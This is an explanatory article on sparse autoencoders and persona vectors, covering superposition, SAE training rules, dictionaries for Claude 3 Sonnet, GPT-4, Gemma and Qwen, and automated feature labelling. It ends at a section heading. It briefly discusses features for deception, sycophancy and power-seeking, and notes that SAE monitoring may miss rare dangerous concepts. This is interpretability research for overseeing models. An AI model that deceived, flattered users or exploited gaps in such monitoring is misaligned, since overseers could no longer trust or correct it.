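# Sparse autoencoder features and persona vectors: monitoring and steering language models through internal directions

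## Activations, directions and superposition

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step to predict the next piece of text. Sparse autoencoder features and persona vectors are two tools for interpreting the intermediate numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that breaks these numbers down into thousands or millions of recurring patterns, called features. A persona vector is a single pattern that researchers compute for a chosen character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

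Sparse autoencoders and persona vectors are both based on the idea that a concept or trait corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's activations. If this is right, researchers can measure how far the activations extend along that direction (monitoring) and push them along it to change the model's behavior (steering).

### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. A transformer, the usual design for language models, then passes these embeddings through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately using thousands of simple units called neurons.

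*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how a transformer's layers work together through the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for each token. Each layer takes its input from this list and adds its result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream. *Talking Heads* found that in two real language models, some layers write information into a small part of the stream and later layers read it from that part.

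An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, each token has 32 residual stream activations, one after each layer. Each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Training sets the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine all these computations. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Post-training then turns that predictor into a usable assistant, for example with sample conversations and rewards for good answers. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and both developers and customers do it. Some concepts take shape long before post-training. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a study of snapshots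 from pre-training in which a simple linear test could separate concepts related to trustworthiness early on.

### Measuring along a direction

Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (2, 1) and the direction for some concept is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Because the direction has length 1, this number is also the projection, the distance that the activation extends along the direction. An activation of (4, −3) is longer, but its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. It is perpendicular to the direction, so it contains none of the concept.

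Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both arrows. The result ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), with 0 for perpendicular arrows. The activation (2, 1) has length 2.24, so its cosine similarity with the direction is 2.0 / 2.24, or 0.89. Doubling the activation to (4, 2) doubles the projection but leaves the cosine at 0.89. Researchers mostly use projections to measure how strongly a concept is present, and cosines to compare two directions.

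The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation. Adding three times the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection onto the direction is 5.0, 3 more than before. The component perpendicular to the direction does not change.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The best-known early sign that such directions exist came from word embeddings. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if the space had a direction for gender. The pattern is less general than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but fewer than 30% in a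 larger and more varied one.

The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) split it into two properties: an activation decomposes into features that people can understand independently of one another, and each feature corresponds to a direction. An activation is then a weighted sum of feature directions. For a passage that is strongly French and slightly legalistic, it might be 2 times the French direction plus 0.5 times the legal one, plus contributions from other features the model represents. Their main theoretical reason for expecting this format is that most of a network's computation is multiplication and addition. A neuron in the next layer can use one dot product to pick out a feature stored along a direction, whereas most other formats would take several layers to decode.

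It is not yet clear how much of a model follows this pattern. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions. These include days of the week and months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral. The weak version holds that some features are directions. Dozens of examples support it, including sentiment, political leaning and the latitude of cities, but it is nearly impossible to refute because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

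A study of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello shows how much the search for directions depends on the choice of concept. Researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to identify the stone on each square. They first had the probes distinguish black from white, and accuracy was 62–75%. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's, which showed that directions in the model's activations did represent the board.

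For these reasons, Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of test data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Even where a direction exists, it can drift between layers and between languages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. So the hypothesis is best taken as a working assumption that has been useful for many concepts but needs checking for each new one.

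### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

Individual neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts. MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately, which makes the neurons special axes of the space and gives some reason to expect concepts to line up with them. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The residual stream has no special axes, because one could rotate it, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

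Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A list of active neurons doesn't reveal what a network is doing if each neuron might stand for any of several things.

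A neuron that appears to represent a single concept can also be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which the texts that most strongly activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activated a real neuron. The survey also describes a neuron for French text in two models from the same family. Switching it off raised the prediction error by 8% in the model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion.

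### The superposition hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues proposed that neurons are polysemantic because a network could store more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but if the directions may deviate slightly from perpendicular, the number that fits grows exponentially with *n*. With more concepts than neurons, some neurons must help represent several concepts. Superposition also causes interference, because an active concept produces nonzero projections onto any concept directions not perpendicular to its own.

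Far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At that ratio, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream by the halfway point of a 50-layer model.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

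The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Call the concepts A to E and give each a unit vector, 72 degrees from the next. The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31 and the cosine of 144 degrees is −0.81. If A alone is active at strength 1, the projection on A's own direction is therefore 1, on its neighbours B and E 0.31, and on C and D −0.81. A rule that keeps readings above 0.5 and sets the others to zero recovers the truth exactly. With more concepts active, the contributions add up:

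| Active at strength 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the neighbours A and B are active, the threshold still identifies the right pair, though it overstates their strength. When A and C are active, both fall below the threshold, and only B, which is inactive, exceeds it. When all five are active, the arrows cancel, and no method could distinguish that state from one with no active concepts.

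The result therefore depends on how often concepts are active together. If each of the five concepts is active independently on 10% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs. At 1%, this falls to about one input in a thousand. Most concepts are rarely active, since few sentences have anything to do with, say, Korean or tax law.

Real models also have far more dimensions than the pentagon's two. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016 in absolute value, compared with the pentagon's 0.31, so a handful of active concepts barely affect one another's readings, though hundreds at once might. According to Shi and colleagues, reading every combination of active concepts correctly with one fixed set of dot products requires the number of dimensions to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of concepts active together.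 A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs the dimensions to grow only roughly in proportion to that number, but it requires much more computation for each reading.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The toy models prove that superposition can happen in a trained network, but not that it is why neurons in large language models are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks, and other mechanisms also make neurons appear polysemantic.

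The simplest way for one neuron to respond to several concepts without superposition is a rotation. If two concepts lie on perpendicular directions and both directions are turned 45 degrees away from the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions remain perpendicular and the concepts don't interfere with each other. It can also happen by chance in small models with spare capacity, where random starting weights can assign several concepts to one neuron and training may never separate them.

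Bricken and colleagues found a third mechanism when they tried to build a model free of superposition. In a simple example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the penalty that training reduces) is then ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that mixes two unrelated situations, even though the model has only one neuron and no overlapping directions.

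Some neurons that appear to respond to several separate concepts may instead respond to a single word form. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work did not check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. For example, a neuron that activates on text about river banks and savings banks may just be tracking the word "bank".

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained language model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the move away from neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as sparse autoencoder features.

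### Two ways to find a direction

If concepts lie along directions that match no single neuron, researchers cannot find those directions by examining neurons one at a time. The supervised approach, which produces persona vectors, starts with a named concept. Researchers collect texts that show the concept and texts that do not, and record the model's activations for both. They then either train a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart or subtract one set's average from the other's to get the direction.

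Computing a direction from contrasting examples takes little compute, and the direction is labelled with the trait the examples were chosen to show, but that label may be wrong. If the sycophantic answers in the collection are also longer and warmer than the rest, the difference in activations will include length and warmth too. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this contamination as a general risk of directions computed from a limited set of contrasting examples. The model also may not use a direction that predicts a trait well. A linear probe can read many properties of the input even from a network with random weights, so showing that the model uses a direction requires changing the activation and observing the effect on the output.

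The unsupervised approach starts without a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from a very large number of activations. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the space has dimensions, but only a few are needed to rebuild each activation. This method can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but the directions come without labels, and a concept of interest may not have a direction of its own.

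Shi and colleagues report one direct comparison between autoencoder features and supervised directions, by Makelov and colleagues. In the task, the small model GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right person's name. Earlier work had established which attributes of the sentence matter, so the researchers could compute a supervised direction for each and use the set as a benchmark. Autoencoders trained on sentences from the task came close to this benchmark. Those trained on general text did worse on every test, though they had also received less tuning.

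## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Most autoencoders pass the input through a narrow middle layer, so they have to compress it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead has a middle layer much wider than its input, with one entry for each feature in its dictionary. A feature's direction stays fixed after training, while its activation strength varies from token to token and is usually zero. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on its own language models. A typical one turns an activation of 4,096 numbers into 50 or 100 active features out of about 65,000.

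### One training step

The language model's weights stay frozen throughout. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record each token's activation at one layer. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations for their dictionaries and found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret.

Researchers rescale activations before training an SAE because the typical length of an activation can differ between layers by orders of magnitude, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues note in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Researchers also exclude some activations, because the training loss squares the error and a few extremely long activations could otherwise outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three public collections of SAEs (Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope) exclude the special tokens that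 mark the start or end of a text or pad it to a fixed length. The Qwen team filtered out extremely long activations, which occurred most often on the first token of a text.

The encoder then takes an activation x and computes one number for each feature:

f = σ(Ex + b)

Each row of the matrix E belongs to one feature, so Ex is a long list of dot products, one per feature. The vector b adds a constant to each, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. The list f that remains is the code. The decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

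x̂ = Df + c

The columns of the matrix D are the feature directions, and c is a constant vector. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of a few directions, which is the form that the linear representation hypothesis proposes for the activation itself. The last step is to compare the two:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The training algorithm adjusts E, D, b and c slightly to reduce the average loss over a batch of activations (4,096 in Gemma Scope 2), then repeats this with the next batch.

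A two-dimensional example shows one pass through an SAE. Take a dictionary of four directions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let the encoder use the same directions with no added constants. Let σ set every result below 1 to zero. For the activation (3, 0.5), the four dot products are 3, 0.5, −3 and −0.5. Only the first passes the threshold, so the code is (3, 0, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0). The reconstruction error is (0, 0.5), whose squared length is 0.25, or 2.7% of the activation's squared length of 9.25. Qian and Scherrer point out in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) that no change to the features can affect this error.

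Without the limit on active entries, the code would not be unique. The codes (3, 0.5, 0, 0), (4, 0.5, 1, 0) and (10, 0.5, 7, 0) all rebuild (3, 0.5) exactly, because the first and third directions cancel. A preference for few and small entries rules out the last two. Finding the sparsest code for a given dictionary is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so the encoder only approximates it in a single step. Bricken and colleagues chose this weak method deliberately, because it can handle billions of activations and because they worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the two should be similarly able to pick features out of superposition.

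### Keeping the code sparse

The obvious penalty is L0, the number of nonzero entries in the code. It is awkward to train with because a small change to a weight usually leaves the count the same, so the training algorithm can't tell which way to adjust the weight. Early SAEs instead used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the entries. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) multiplied each entry by the length of its feature's direction before adding them up. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

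L1 has a drawback in that it penalizes an entry's size as well as its presence. With λ set to 1 in the example above, the first entry f₁ adds (3 − f₁)² + f₁ to the loss, which is lowest when f₁ is 2.5. The second entry's contribution is lowest at zero. The penalty therefore removes the small entry, as intended, but it also reduces the large one, an effect called shrinkage. The share of squared length lost doubles to 5.4%. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured losses of up to about 25% of a feature's strength in Pythia 70M, a small open language model, when about 22 features were active per token. The gated SAE, an early fix, calculates whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

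Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. In their TopK SAE, σ keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so nothing shrinks the surviving entries and researchers can choose the number of active features directly. But TopK gives a comma as many features as a dense technical term. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features per token. It pools the entries for a whole batch of tokens and keeps the largest ones, so the number can vary from token to token.

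JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, learned during training. Entries above the threshold pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs this way, with an L0 penalty. To handle the jumps at the thresholds, they used a smooth approximation when computing threshold updates. In the two-dimensional example with λ = 1, keeping an entry adds 1 to the penalty and reduces the squared error by the entry's square. Keeping it therefore lowers the total loss only if the entry exceeds 1, which is the threshold used in the example.

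The table below applies the four rules to three activations, with the same directions as before. Each rule uses three active entries in total.

| Activation | L1, λ = 1 | TopK, *k* = 1 | BatchTopK, average of 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5) | (2.5, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (2, 1.5) | (1.5, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) |
| (0.4, 0.3) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
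| Total squared error | 1.25 | 2.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

TopK must use an entry on the short third activation and has none left for the 1.5 in the second. These activations exaggerate the disadvantage. On real activations, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs better than L1 at the same sparsity, and that its lead grows with dictionary size. McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives. JumpReLU also let them penalize features that are active too often, and with a strong penalty, no feature was active on more than 10% of tokens.

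Matryoshka SAEs, from a 2025 paper by Bussmann and colleagues, address a fault that all of these rules share. If a dictionary has one feature for dogs and another for poodles, a text about a poodle should activate both. But the SAE can use fewer active features by building the dog direction into the poodle feature and leaving the dog feature off. The dog feature then seems to represent dogs in general but fails on poodles, a problem called absorption. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. The first block of features must reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first two blocks together, and so on, which favors general features in the early blocks. Gemma Scope 2 also used this kind of training, though McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open question whether it stops broad features from splitting into narrow ones.

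Better reconstruction at the same sparsity is a limited goal. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature. It would have a separate entry for each possible activation, so it would explain nothing.

### Features that never activate

Many features in a large dictionary are dead. Templeton and colleagues count a feature as dead if it doesn't activate once in 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues use the same definition. A dead feature tends to stay dead because it gets no training signal to improve. If the encoder's result for a feature is negative on every token, ReLU outputs zero, and a small change to the feature's weights still leaves the output at zero. In a TopK SAE, the same thing happens to any feature that is never among the top *k*.

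Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by resampling, periodically resetting the encoder weights of features that had not activated for a long time to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues made two changes that have since become common. They initialized each feature's encoder weights to equal its decoder direction, and they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active features missed. In their experiments, up to 90% of features died without such measures, while only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million features trained with them. The Qwen team used the same auxiliary loss and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs.

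Chaudhry and colleagues argue that these remedies treat a symptom. They call the problem feature starvation and trace it to dictionaries in which many directions are nearly parallel. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1) are about 6 degrees apart. An activation of (1, 0) should turn on only the first feature, and an activation of (0.995, 0.1) only the second. A shift of 0.1 in the activation should thus switch one feature off and the other on. An encoder that consists of one matrix and a ReLU has difficulty learning such abrupt changes across thousands of similar directions, and some features permanently stop activating.

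Their best evidence comes from artificial data, for which they built the true dictionary and chose how similar its 1,024 directions were. Few features died when the directions were independent, but when they were very similar, 97.7% of the features died in a TopK SAE with 16 active features. Their adaptive elastic net SAE reduced that share to 40.9%. It adjusts the L1 penalty for each feature according to how active the feature has been, and adds a penalty on squared entries, which tends to spread activation across similar features.

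The results on language models are less clear. In Llama 3.1 8B, with about 64 active features per token, the new design cut the share of dead features from 80% to 45%, but the variance it explained fell from 58% to 40%. In Pythia 70M, it reduced the share of dead features at 32 active features (1.3%, against 13.9% for TopK) but increased it at 16 (6.6%, against 2.3%). Chaudhry and colleagues also trained the TopK SAEs without the auxiliary loss that most teams now use, and on about 400 million tokens, one hundredth of what Gao and colleagues used for their largest dictionary. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence about the SAEs that researchers work with.

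The paper's explanation also contradicts itself. Its formula gives the smallest penalty to features that are often active, but its discussion of the Pythia results attributes the improvement to penalizing those features more. Similar directions probably do make features die, since the artificial data isolates that factor. We don't know whether they are the main cause in practice, and Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that some of their remaining dead features represent things too rare to have appeared during training.

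### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron, in detail. It was unclear at the time whether the method would work on a model in practical use.

Templeton and colleagues answered this in May 2024 with three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. (Their paper appeared again as a preprint in May 2026.) They used the residual stream halfway through the model, expecting abstract concepts there. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Dead features took up a growing share of the larger dictionaries:

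| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The third dictionary was eight times as large as the second but had only a little over four times as many live features.

Training at this size takes a lot of compute, so Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller runs that predict the results of larger ones. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so a fixed amount can go towards a larger dictionary or a longer run. They found the best split for a range of compute levels. The loss at that split fell as a power law, so each doubling of compute cut it by roughly the same percentage. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the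 best number of steps. They used these results to choose how long to train the largest dictionary, but acknowledged that a low loss is only a rough proxy for interpretable features.

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 followed in June 2024. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its 16 million features are dead, so it has more live features than the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The team also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, which makes the method harder to apply to the biggest models.

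The scaling law fitted by Gao and colleagues includes an error that remains however many features the autoencoder has. For GPT-4, this error levels off at about 20% of the variance with 32 active features per token, and at about 18% with 128. These figures are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the sizes of the dictionaries the researchers trained. One possible reason the error remains is that activations contain some noise, or some structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture.

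The two teams differ on how much data a larger dictionary needs. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that each concept must appear in the training data some fixed number of times, so the data needed would grow in proportion to the number of features. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4, doubling the number of features took only about 1.6 times as many tokens. They expect this trend to break down eventually, since there would otherwise be almost no data per feature.

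### What the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contain

The best-known feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in each. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. It responded more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model's responses identified it as the bridge.

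Other features are more abstract. One in the smallest dictionary became active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program. It also became active on the misspelling in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It responded to division by zero and invalid function inputs too, and Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. Another feature represents functions that add numbers. It responded to the function name "bar" both when that function performed addition and when it only called another function that did. Other features represent individual people, countries, and positions in a list, whatever the items are.

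These examples are hand-picked. A broader check compared a random sample of features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the SAE's features were evidently not just copies of the model's neurons.

The researchers also found features for deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and dangerous knowledge such as how to make biological weapons. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of these features. A model that can follow a detective story needs some representation of lying, so having one doesn't show that it lies to its users.

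Related features tend to have similar directions. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries are farther still. Larger dictionaries divide such regions more finely. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, an effect called feature splitting. Some concepts are missing from the smallest dictionary. For example, the two larger ones have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart there.

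Even the largest dictionary lacks features for some concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. To see what determines whether a concept has a feature, they tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether the concept was central to any of them.

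Whether a concept got a feature depended largely on how often it occurred in the training text. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would then need a dictionary with around a billion live features for an even chance, more than 80 times as many as the largest one had.

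This rule matters for using SAEs to watch for dangerous behavior, because some of the most worrying concepts may be rare in ordinary text. Its scope is uncertain, though. Templeton and colleagues tested concrete concepts with one-word names and estimated their frequency by searching for those words, which also counts, for example, uses of "lead" that don't refer to the metal. They trained the SAEs on text much like Claude's training data, so the experiment can't show whether the SAE's data or Claude's matters. If the SAE's data matters, a smaller dictionary could find a rare concept when trained on text rich in that concept. The reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

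### Open dictionaries and related designs

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are proprietary, so outside researchers can't record their activations and mostly depend on SAEs for models with public weights. The broadest collection is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs of about 16,000 and 262,000 features for every layer, and some with a million features at four depths. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying the work involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters.

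Qwen-Scope contains 14 sets of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model's SAEs can together have more parameters than the model itself. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, while the SAE encoder and decoder at each layer together have about 540 million weights, or more than 19 billion over 36 layers.

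*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the Qwen3 models that have learned to follow instructions, and compares them with the earlier collections:

| Collection | Language models | What the SAEs reconstruct | Sparsity rule | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | TopK | Public |
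| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | JumpReLU | Proprietary |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | TopK | Proprietary |
| Qwen3 instruct SAEs | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | JumpReLU | Public |

The choice of model affects what a researcher can study. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. Questions about an assistant's character concern the finished chat model. Gemma Scope 2 covers both base and chat models. McDougall and colleagues first trained each SAE on the base model, then fine-tuned it on the chat model's answers to real users' prompts. Earlier work at DeepMind had found that most features carry over between base and chat models.

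Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, despite the size of this release. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new SAE designs than about tracing how features in different layers interact and about practical uses such as debugging strange behavior.

Two methods related to the SAE serve that last purpose. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features, so, unlike an SAE, it describes the layer's computation rather than the contents of an activation. If the attention patterns are held constant, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is linear, which makes chains of influence much easier to follow. Some transcoders also have a skip connection, a matrix that models the linear part of the layer's computation so that the features only need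 to account for the rest. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers, or even several models, with one shared dictionary, so it can represent a concept as one feature where separate SAEs would find a copy in every layer. Cross-layer transcoders combine the two ideas by using shared features to predict the outputs of many MLP layers. When McDougall and colleagues traced how a Gemma model completed a prompt, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on its answer.

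## How features are named and scored

The features in a trained SAE have index numbers but no names. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is number 31,164,353. Researchers can study a few features by hand but not millions, so they have language models write labels and then test them.

### From a number to a label

The usual way to name a feature starts with the texts that activate it most. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used this method to label all 36,864 features of an SAE for SmolLM2, a small open language model. Marcílio-Jr and Eler ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and kept the 16 passages that activated each feature most strongly. They put double angle brackets around the tokens that activated the feature and had GPT-5-mini write a short description of it from these passages.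 GPT-5-mini described feature 18379 as representing words for actions in a user interface, especially "click", in step-by-step instructions.

Some of the other labels are less convincing. The label for feature 9529 also mentions "click", along with key names, button labels and the "un" in "unplug", which makes the two features hard to tell apart. The label for feature 11714 lists file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", which suggests the feature mixes several concepts. Several labels, including the one for 18379, also mention double angle brackets. These brackets probably come from the labelling prompt, but Marcílio-Jr and Eler list them among the concepts their tool revealed.

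Other researchers have tried to make labels easier to check. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free text with a structured language, which made labels shorter and more consistent without making them less accurate. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had a language model propose competing labels and write prompts to test them. A test prompt for feature 18379 might use "click" for the sound of a camera. They report that this method produces better labels than a single attempt.

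### Testing a label on new text

A label implies a prediction about which other texts will activate the feature. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested such predictions for neurons by giving a second language model only the label and having it guess the activation on each token of a passage. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed cheaper tests for SAE features. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four tests now in use:

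| Test | What the scoring model does with the label | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Guesses the feature's activation on every token | Correlation between guesses and true activations |
| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the feature | Separation of active from inactive passages (0.5 is chance) |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | Separation of correctly from wrongly marked tokens (0.5 is chance) |
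| Purity | Grades passages from 0 to 2 for how well they fit the label | Whether the strongest activations fall on the best-fitting passages |

Suppose a feature's activations on "Click the red button now" are 8, 0, 0, 2 and 0. A model that predicts 10 for "Click" and 0 for every other word has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activations, although it misses the activation on "button". A high simulation score can therefore come mostly from the strongest activations.

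### Why the strongest examples mislead

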